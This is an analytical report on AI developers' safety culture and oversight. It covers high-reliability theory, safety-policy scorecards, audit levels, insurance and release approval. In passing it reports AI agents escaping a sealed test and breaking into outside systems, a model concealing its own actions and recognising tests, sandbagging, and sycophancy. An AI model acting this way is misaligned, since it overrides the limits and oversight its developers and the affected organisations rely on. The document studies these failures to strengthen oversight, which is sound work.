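- Preoccupation with failure: staff treat a small lapse as a symptom of something worse. When a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in, commanders sent the planes in the air to bases on land. The sailor received a public commendation.
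- Reluctance to simplify: staff distrust the feeling that they have seen a problem before. In 1990 the crew of an Avianca airliner told New York controllers that they were running out of fuel, but never declared an emergency. The controllers handled it as a routine delay, and the plane crashed with empty tanks.
- Sensitivity to operations: somebody always knows what is actually happening, whatever the plan was. When traffic gets heavy, controllers with time to spare stand behind a busy colleague and watch the screen for conflicts.
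- Commitment to resilience: staff prepare to recover from surprises they can't prevent. A carrier keeps a tanker plane ready to refuel jets that fail to land, and the crew can put up a net to catch one that can't land normally.
- Deference to expertise: decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem. Even a junior sailor on the flight deck can halt operations on seeing a danger. Rochlin and colleagues had expected a warship to run on formal orders and salutes, and its flexibility surprised them.

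*Managing the Unexpected* also describes what happens without these habits. In May 2000 a crew in New Mexico set fire to a hillside to burn off dead wood that could have fed a larger fire. They burned one acre as a test, much as a developer might try a model on a few users, and then went ahead. But their leader had rated the job's difficulty on the wrong scale, which somebody had posted online by mistake, so the crew was too small. The inner edge of the fire would not go out, half the firefighters were exhausted by midnight, and a dispatcher would not approve a fresh crew until a supervisor arrived in the morning. Each problem looked minor, and people treated it that way. The fire eventually burned 48,000 acres and 235 homes.

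*Managing the Unexpected* says that it is hard to spot reasons to call off a planned burn when twenty people are there ready to start. Anyone running a trial in the week before a product launch has the same difficulty spotting reasons to delay.

### Why accidents may happen anyway

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought good habits could not prevent every disaster. He wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape, but a light in the control room made it appear closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply.

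Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't understand at the time. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another so quickly that nobody can pause to think. Extra safety devices may not help, since each is one more part that can fail or mislead somebody. The two properties also call for opposite kinds of management, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to follow central orders immediately.

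*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) gives the usual reply that reliable organisations centralise their goals and culture but let people on the spot make the decisions. The Berkeley group found roughly this on aircraft carriers. Their finding shows that centralised goals and local decisions are compatible, but not that accidents are avoidable. In 2001 the American submarine *Greeneville* surfaced under a Japanese ship and killed nine people, after crew members failed to question their commander. APSF (2003), a patient safety newsletter, said the submarine's culture had gone from high to low reliability within hours. If an organisation can lose the label that quickly, the theory can explain almost any accident afterwards but is much less useful for predicting one.

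The AI incidents of 2026 fit half of Perrow's account. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a service for supplying software, which is the kind of interaction he described. But the tests were not tightly coupled. OpenAI had more than six weeks between its staff's first warning signs and the break-in at Hugging Face, and it could have stopped the tests on any day. Releasing a model in stages similarly loosens the coupling, because gates and rollbacks give people time to work out what is wrong, though publishing the weights takes much of that time away.

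Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) explains how an organisation can waste the time it has. Rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets were supposed to keep hot gas away from the joints, but gas damaged some of them on early flights. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that there was still a margin of safety, and accepted it, so the next damaged seal looked normal. On the night before a very cold launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying. Their managers overruled them, a seal failed, and seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that most of the people involved had followed the rules. She used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people gradually come to accept a fault because it hasn't yet caused a disaster.

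NASA made a similar mistake in 2003, when debris struck the wing of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch. Managers called the strike "almost in-family", meaning that they largely understood it. OpenAI's staff did something like this in June 2026, when they correctly traced a security alert to an evaluation and let the run continue, although knowing where the alert came from didn't make it harmless.

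Every model is released with some known faults, but developers can refuse to raise a release gate's limits when a model exceeds them.

### Dietterich's argument

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich applied this research to AI before models like GPT-6 existed. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Powerful technology magnifies human errors and design errors.
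2. In high-risk uses of AI, such errors could be catastrophic.
3. An organisation deploys every AI system, so its staff and the software have to be reliable together.
4. High-reliability organisations have managed to avoid catastrophes in other dangerous work.
5. In some situations, no organisation could achieve high reliability.

He concludes that only organisations that maintain high reliability should deploy high-risk AI, and that nobody should deploy it where high reliability is impossible.

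The claim about magnification is even more plausible now than in 2018, because so many products run on the same set of weights. Dietterich illustrates the last premise with face recognition. The South Wales Police used it at 15 public events to catch 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but it also raised 2,451 false alarms, or 91.3% of all its alarms. Officers could still use such a system well if they had time to check each alarm, but they would not have that time if the software ran in a body camera during a gunfight.

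The premise about past success is the weakest. Researchers chose organisations with good safety records and then looked for shared habits, so they can't be sure that organisations with bad records lacked those habits. They also studied only parts of organisations. *Organizing for Reliability* notes that these parts did not necessarily represent the whole, since an aircraft carrier's crew also has to handle supplies, housing and food for six thousand people. A developer might likewise have an excellent security team and a careless product team.

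Dietterich's conclusion is also hard to apply to a general release. He had in mind police forces and navies, which choose a system and train people to use it. When anyone can buy access to a model, most of the people deploying it fall far short of this standard, and the developer cannot bring them up to it. His rule, taken literally, would forbid any general release of a high-risk model. A more workable version would require the developer to limit the public product until it is no longer high-risk when ordinary customers use it, and to offer the withheld capabilities only to vetted organisations. Anthropic attempts this with Fable and Mythos.

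Dietterich also wants AI systems to monitor staff for overconfidence and complacency, and to have the power to halt operations. Giving AI this role would require some care today, because Anthropic has found Claude Mythos Preview concealing its own actions.

### Whether the theory fits AI developers

An aircraft carrier's crew launches similar aircraft thousands of times and finds out within seconds whether a landing has worked. Anthropic, by contrast, released three versions of Fable between June and November 2026. It learned in August that one of its models had broken into a real system in January, and finding out whether a chatbot was making people lonelier would take even longer.

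According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reliable organisations also limit how much they learn by trial and error. Releasing a model in stages is a form of trial and error, so it is compatible with that limit only if the worst likely error at each stage is small enough to survive.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons why learning slowly, as older industries did, may not be enough. Some harms from AI could be irreversible, models' abilities can improve before safeguards are ready, and competition rewards speed. Unlike the equipment in older industries, a model might also hide dangerous abilities from its testers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that the technology changes too fast for a stable scientific consensus to form, so experts may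 not agree on what good practice is.

On the other hand, carriers are less stable than they look. Sailors leave every few years, the weather changes by the hour, and Rochlin and colleagues point out that nobody on the ship can know every task that safe flying requires. Crews cope with these changes through constant training, but their aircraft don't acquire new abilities every few months.

The theory therefore offers little help in predicting what a new model will do. It fits much better the work that staff have to do whichever model they have, such as answering alerts, checking that the logs are running and passing on warnings. The best-documented failures of 2026 were largely in this kind of work. Anthropic left transcripts unread, and OpenAI's staff didn't pass on what they knew about the agents' message board. Dietterich's version of the five principles covers OpenAI's case almost exactly,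 since it recommends spreading reports of anomalies throughout the organisation in the hope that somebody with the right expertise will see them.

### What an outsider can observe

Outsiders can't attend a developer's meetings, but they can find public evidence of some of these habits. The best evidence is hard for a careless developer to fake.

A developer that is preoccupied with failure will find failures, and should publish some of them. Disclosure is better evidence of candour when the developer reveals a problem that others had not noticed. Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion into its systems when OpenAI came forward, so OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for long. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the first affected organisations it reached had not noticed, although it went looking only after OpenAI's announcement. Outsiders should be careful not to trust a developer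 less for every fault it publishes, because developers would then publish fewer.

Stopping a release is also good evidence of a developer's reliability, especially if it cost the developer money. Anthropic's decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available qualifies, because its own policy would have allowed the release. However, a company can exaggerate a delay or cancel a product that nobody wanted. When a government stops a release, outsiders learn about the government's caution but very little about the developer's. For example, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reported.

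Staff also need to be able to object without losing their jobs. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy by June 2026. A policy is easy to write, so outsiders should also look at how companies have treated people who spoke up. The index's reviewers considered Meta's policy reasonable, but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising it. Anthropic has promised not to use such agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

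Safety staff can achieve little by objecting if they have no power. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for having its Safety Advisory Group, but only 50% for the group's ability to challenge management, because the company's leaders can make decisions without the group. A committee of OpenAI's board can reverse those decisions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer both approves releases and oversees compliance with the policy, so it is unclear who would object if the officer made a mistake. At either company, one documented case of safety staff delaying a launch would be better evidence of their power than an organisation chart.

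Finally, outsiders can check whether a developer keeps its promises if those promises are specific enough. Elon Musk's company xAI promised to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (also called a system card). An earlier draft of xAI's safety policy had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for hacking, and the final policy, published in August, left all the thresholds out.

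Small wording changes can matter too. Google DeepMind once wrote in its policy that its safety cases "will be updated" as it learned more. In the next version, it wrote that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Anyone can find such changes by comparing the versions, but it is hard to tell whether the company's practice also changed. Anthropic at least published its reasons when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

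### How developers have scored

Three groups of researchers have scored developers on their policies, their promises and their general conduct.

Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the safety policies of twelve companies. They took 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each policy from 0 to 100% on each criterion. One or two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it. The median company scored 18%. According to METR, all twelve policies contain accountability provisions, but seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

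A company that combined the best provision from each of the twelve policies would have scored 54%. The gap between this hypothetical company and the median was widest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Developers could close much of that gap without new science, because banks and airlines have had risk officers and auditors for decades.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company pays outsiders to find faults, and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on about three-quarters of them, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies scored 53% on average.

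The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce the risks of AI, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators. The overall score runs from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Safety policy (Stelling and colleagues) | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | General conduct (Future of Life Institute) |
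|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | 2.28 (C) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | 1.32 (D+) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Made no promises | 0.65 (F) |

OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because the two standards were so different. A company could satisfy many of the White House questions with one public example of the right kind of work, but the policies had to match the practices of industries that have managed deadly risks for decades.

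Anthropic and OpenAI take the top two places in all three assessments. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because all three depend heavily on what companies choose to publish, and these two publish a lot.

The scores for safety policies measure what a company has written. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could follow its policy badly or do much more than it requires. They also scored whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company could earn marks for a danger threshold set far too high. SaferAI had helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The assessment predates the current version of Anthropic's policy.

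In the White House study, a zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. This matters most for the security of model weights, because companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves. On that measure, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The study also gives an average of 22.9%, which doesn't match its own counts.) Some high marks are just as hard to interpret. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound because they had no models that made either. Even a deserved mark doesn't show that the promise changed what a company did, since it might have done the same work anyway.

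The index covers more of what companies do, including lawsuits and reported incidents. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. But some of the index's indicators have little to do with reliability, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence for now or answered the institute's own survey.

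The institute concedes that it can't verify what companies report and that its method may undervalue safety culture, the main subject of the research on carriers. Its reviewers received their evidence on 3 June 2026 and gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ each for assessing risks. By that date, OpenAI's agents had already reached the internet from a sealed test, and Claude had broken into real systems at least twice. The reviewers had no way to find out, and Anthropic didn't yet know about its own cases. A company that never searches its transcripts could go years without any such incidents to report.

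## How independent auditors could check a developer

A developer holds most of the evidence about its own safety work and benefits when others read it favourably. It can mislead them without lying, because staff who have spent months on a model and want to release it will tend to accept the more reassuring explanation of an odd result, and outsiders usually see only what the staff concluded. Some of the evidence would help attackers get past the model's safeguards, so the developer can't safely publish all of it. An audit avoids this problem by having independent experts examine the non-public evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as accountants do with a company's finances.

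### Claims that outsiders can verify

In 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. The paper urged developers to make verifiable claims, which are precise enough for outsiders to test against evidence. For example, outsiders can check the claim "Our safety committee approved this model before any customer used it" if they can see the committee's records, whereas "We take safety seriously" is too vague to test. The paper proposed several ways to make such checks possible, including third-party audits, rewards for finding faults and a shared record of AI incidents.

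Brundage recalls in *The Launch of AVERI* that the paper also linked auditing to the race between AI developers. A company that can confirm its rivals are following the same rules has less reason to cut corners. Brundage has since left OpenAI and co-founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes auditing.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into a detailed proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security. They would also judge its practices against outside standards, because a developer could otherwise pass by promising very little. Several co-authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the proposal, but they are frank about what each kind of audit would miss.

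### Why an audit should cover the whole company

An auditor could thoroughly examine one model, correctly find it safe, and still misjudge its developer. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this can happen, and events in 2025 and 2026 illustrate most of them.

A developer has many models, and the audited one may be the best behaved. The Hugging Face break-in mainly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release, so an audit of ChatGPT would not have covered that model. The same model can also run with different settings. An auditor who tested only Anthropic's public product would have had no reason to suspect that the biology filters were off for contractors.

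A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request in one conversation but help with it when somebody splits it into harmless-looking pieces across several accounts. A company may also protect its public product well but secure the model's weights poorly, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditor tested.

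The proposal has auditors examine a developer's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. If a developer can't account for a large share of its computing power, it may be training a model it hasn't disclosed. Records of who decided what and interviews with the people involved help auditors judge how far to trust the rest of the evidence.

### Four levels of assurance

An audit can be a three-week test or a permanent presence in the company, and anyone relying on it needs to know which. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels and give their own loose estimates of the costs.

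| Level | Duration and cost | Access | Methods | Example of a conclusion | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities; some red-teaming; interviews with key staff | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
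| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view inside key systems; full safety cases; decision records; samples of logs and training data | Repeats of some of the company's own tests; extensive red-teaming; checks for sandbagging; interviews across departments | The auditors reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release gate | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
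| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything, including weights, training data and internal messages about safety | Review of major decisions as they happen; continuous automated monitoring; accounts of all computing power | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties; compromised chips |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The same, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice visits to facilities | Several independent teams; unannounced inspections; tests of chips for tampering; rewards for whistleblowers | The company kept to agreed limits on dangerous training, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

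At the first two levels, auditors can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At the third and fourth, they try to test that assumption. The fourth level resembles the inspections that support arms-control treaties, and could one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI. The fourth level's exception for cryptography looks less remote now that Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed the weaknesses they found.

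Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer and, in the near term, the second for those closest to the state of the art. In January 2026, they considered the third very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible. A $1 million audit would add less than 1% to the cost of building a leading model, so money is not the main obstacle.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer says that its new model passed the release gate at the end of the sample protocol's second stage. At that gate, the safety committee can approve the next stage only if there have been fewer than ten serious unauthorised actions. The developer reports nine, but its staff saw eleven, two of which somebody filed as software bugs.

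At the first level, the auditor reads the gate's conditions and the committee's signed statement, interviews the committee's chair, and finds that all three agree. The auditor can report that the company has a gate and that nothing contradicts its claim to have followed it, but has only the company's word for the figure of nine.

At the second level, the auditor also gets the committee's minutes, the incident logs and a sample of transcripts. If the minutes show that the committee met two days after the release, the auditor can reject the claim immediately. The two missing incidents are harder to find. A random 5% sample of transcripts has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95²). The auditor would do better to examine the sessions that monitors flagged, or to ask engineers which incidents they argued about. The auditor would also compare the statistical behaviour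 of the tested and released models, in case the company passed the gate with one version and released another.

At the third level, the auditors have all the transcripts and can run their own monitors on them during the stage. They would probably find both incidents before the committee met. They would also notice if somebody loosened the definition of "serious" on day 25. They could still miss the incidents if the company had altered the logs before the auditors saw them.

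The fourth level is meant to close that gap. Tamper-evident logs would show any alteration, and signed records from the chips would show which model had run on them and when. With these, the company could not easily give a favoured customer early access to the model on undeclared machines.

Even then, the auditors would have confirmed only that the company followed its gate, not that ten serious incidents is a sensible limit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there are no generally accepted criteria yet for judging that.

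### What outside reviewers have checked

Most outside evaluators in 2025 had no more access than an ordinary customer. METR came closest to auditing, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that the organisation had not meant to present its earlier work as an audit or as meaningful oversight.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models was very low but not negligible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could judge both the argument and what the public would not see. METR admitted that it took many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that a developer determined to game the review could have done so. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first level 1 audits, which seems right because that level relies heavily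 on the company's own statements.

Such a review can still embarrass a company. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of model use, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the argument depended substantially on non-public evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out of the report.

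METR tried a broader format in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine non-public evidence about whether AI agents could cause harm inside the companies, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Each company received a private report and could decide which of its non-public evidence METR published. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* discloses that the companies also saw a draft a week before publication, for notice rather than approval. METR had offered them a "silent exit option", which let a company drop out quietly. The pilot went beyond level 1 by covering internal models at four companies, but those companies were not under much scrutiny because they could leave unnoticed.

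The deepest access so far began in October 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to redact some sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions.

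The first result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance. METR had the right to disclose these redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR's access fits level 2 or higher, but the assessment was not a level 2 audit because it covered one question in a short time.

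No developer had announced a completed second-level audit by early December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to engage an external auditor by 31 December. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits, and a contract for a three-week review would apparently satisfy it.

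### Who pays the auditor

Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Enron had paid the firm about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor that earns that much from a client has a strong reason to give that client the benefit of the doubt.

Under the proposal, an auditor's fee would never depend on its findings, no auditor would rely heavily on one client, and staff would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. From level 3 upwards, the fee would have to come from a source other than the audited company, such as an insurer, a pool run by a regulator or an industry-wide levy.

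Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work, but one experiment on pollution is encouraging. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and the auditors regularly reported figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. In an experiment reported in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment alone mattered. Emissions readings are also easier to recheck than judgements about an AI model would be.

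Donations fund METR, so it avoids the problem of fees, although it discloses that AI companies provide free access and usage. Money is only one source of dependence. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's authority at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that other critics object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI.

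METR's critical review in May is good evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but weaker evidence that it would risk losing its access by reporting something that could stop a major release. METR concedes that it depends on good working relationships with companies and that this dependence affected the design of its four-company pilot. A legal right of access would solve more of this problem than new conflict-of-interest rules, because the auditor would no longer need the company's goodwill.

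### Checklists and rigged tests

Financial auditing also shows how checklists can replace judgement. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, has repeatedly criticised them for ticking boxes in ways that could miss deeper problems. Checklists remain in use because they make results comparable and make it harder for a company to find a lenient auditor.

Brundage and colleagues propose fixing the goals of an audit but letting the auditor choose the methods, and the auditor should attack the system as a hired hacker would. A separate body would then repeat some audits with the same access to see whether it reached the same conclusions. This seems the right compromise, but repeating an audit takes nearly as much skilled work as the original.

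A company can also build a product to perform better in tests than in normal use. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the fraud by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads.

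Auditors can test the public product through ordinary customer accounts and compare the results with those from the version the company supplied. They can also keep their questions secret and require the company not to train on them. These measures work well against a company that tunes its model to known tests. But a model may recognise a test even if nobody planned for it to, and this can happen in a customer account too. To detect this, auditors need more than a customer's access, because they have to look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

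### Keeping secrets

Every additional auditor raises the risk that a company's methods will leak, for example through a lost laptop. The worry is reasonable, since a group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview partly through a contractor. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Companies can also require auditors to work on site, or divide the most sensitive material among several people.

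Software may eventually let auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small systems that were not in real use.

Because of secrecy, readers of METR's November assessment also have to take much of its reasoning on trust, as they would with a report by Anthropic. But METR gains less from a favourable answer and can say when a redaction matters.

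### Too few auditors and too little time

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Whether that is enough depends on the level of audit. Suppose, for illustration, that a second-level audit takes ten people six months. Auditing a dozen developers once a year would then take 60 person-years, which the field could barely manage, and only by doing less other work. A third-level audit that permanently placed 20 people at each developer would need 240 people, or most of the field.

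Consulting firms could supply more staff, and Anthropic is already working with Accenture. But firms new to the field may not know how an AI evaluation can go wrong. EconoTimes reported that Solaiman, now policy chief at Hugging Face, said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Audit findings also become outdated. At the recent pace, the time horizon of the best models would roughly triple during a six-month audit, and the report may describe a model the company has already replaced. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

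Brundage and colleagues propose basing the timing of each check on how quickly the thing it covers changes. Auditors would review governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident when it happens, and monitor the behaviour of models continuously. They would state which model version and settings each finding applies to, and the finding would no longer be valid if either changed significantly.

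An auditor can't complete a second-level audit within a 30-day release stage, but could study the company's committees, monitors and incident reports beforehand, since those change slowly. During the stage, the auditor would check only the new model and whether staff had followed the usual process. Preparing for a check can also reveal problems before the auditor arrives. Anthropic, for example, found its fourth break-in while assembling transcripts for METR.

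### What insurers could add

Insurers can give a developer a financial reason to accept an audit. Suppose an insurer thinks a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion loss. The insurer would have to charge more than $10 million a year to cover that risk. If a $1 million audit convinced the insurer that the chance was only 0.5%, it could lower the premium by about $5 million. The insurer loses money if it relies on an audit that understates the risk, so it is better for the insurer to pay the auditors than for the developer to do so.

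Underwriters Laboratories is a good precedent for independent auditors. Insurers backed its founding in the 1890s, when they were paying for fires caused by faulty electrical equipment. Its safety mark now appears on about 22 billion products a year.

Insurers set prices from records of past losses, and they have few for frontier AI. Some insurers are excluding all harm caused by AI from their policies. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for the everyday risks of using AI, such as a business losing data because of a model's mistake.

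It would do much less about catastrophes. An insurer that will pay at most $1 billion has no reason to charge more for an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage than for an equally likely one that would do $1 billion.

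## Who decides that the evidence is enough

An audit can establish whether a developer's claims are true, but someone still has to decide whether those claims justify a release. This decision is hardest when the evidence is inconclusive, as Anthropic's evidence was on whether Claude Mythos Preview had reached the threshold for known weapons. The outcome then depends largely on who has the burden of proof.

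### The burden of proof

Whoever has the burden of proof must produce enough evidence and loses otherwise. In a criminal trial the prosecution has this burden, so the defendant goes free if the evidence could point either way. A separate rule, the standard of proof, sets how much evidence is enough.

The same evidence can block a model's release or allow it, depending on who has to prove what. Suppose that, after all the tests, a fair judge would put the chance of a new model causing grave harm at 10%. The developer can't release the model if it has to show that the chance is below 1%, but the government can't stop the release if it has to show that the chance is above 50%.

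Countries can assign the decision in at least four ways:

| Arrangement | Who has to convince whom | If the evidence is inconclusive | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer decides | Staff convince their own leadership | Leadership chooses | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| The developer decides but must publish | The same, and outsiders can criticise the reasons | Leadership chooses and has to explain itself | California's Senate Bill 53 |
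| The government reviews without a veto | Officials convince the developer to wait | The developer chooses | The US executive order of June 2026 |
| The government must approve | The developer convinces a regulator | The model stays unreleased | New medicines and airliners |

Many proposals for AI fall between the last two rows, because they give the government the power to block releases without requiring its approval. Under these proposals, a release goes ahead if officials do nothing, whereas an approval requirement would hold it back until they approved it.

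### What approval demands of medicines and aircraft

American drug law once let companies sell a new drug unless the regulator objected, and now requires the regulator to approve it first. In 1937 a company sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous liquid, which killed more than 100 people. Congress then required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it, but a company could go ahead if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) didn't object within a set time, normally 60 days. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete. In other countries, thalidomide caused severe malformations in roughly 10,000 babies. In 1962 Congress barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had approved it, and also required them to prove that it worked.

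A company now tests a drug on a few dozen people, then a few hundred, then often thousands, in trials that usually take years. The FDA's review takes most of another year, and the application fee is more than $4 million. The delay and expense also harm patients. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, though other researchers attribute part of the fall to other causes. Regulators also have a reason to be too slow, since the public will blame them for approving a dangerous drug but will rarely notice the patients who died waiting for a good one.

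The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) typically takes five to nine years to certify a new type of aircraft. Even that process can fail if the regulator depends on the company. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX and did not fully understand flight software that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. An AI regulator would be similarly tempted to rely on the developer, because the developer employs most of the people who understand the model.

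In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) sketches how approval might work for AI. Regulators would use independent tests to decide whether to authorise a high-risk model. If the results fell short, regulators could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Eventually, the largest training runs might also need approval in advance, as rocket launches do.

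Belfield expected the burden to be light because only a few companies could train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. Anthropic now releases new versions of Fable more often than that. A regulator that could review five models at a time, spending 60 days on each, would finish about 30 a year. If ten developers each submitted five versions a year, its backlog would grow by 20 models a year. It would have to approve minor updates without a full review, which is risky because the update that made GPT-4o flatter users also looked minor.

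### Testing agreements in the United States

The United States began with voluntary testing. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 with the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* (Desmarais, 2026). CAISI tests their models before release for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical weapons.

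JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* says that testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may receive models with weakened safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. But CAISI can't stop a release, whatever it finds.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

President Donald Trump's order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set out a more elaborate review. It works in this order:

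1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
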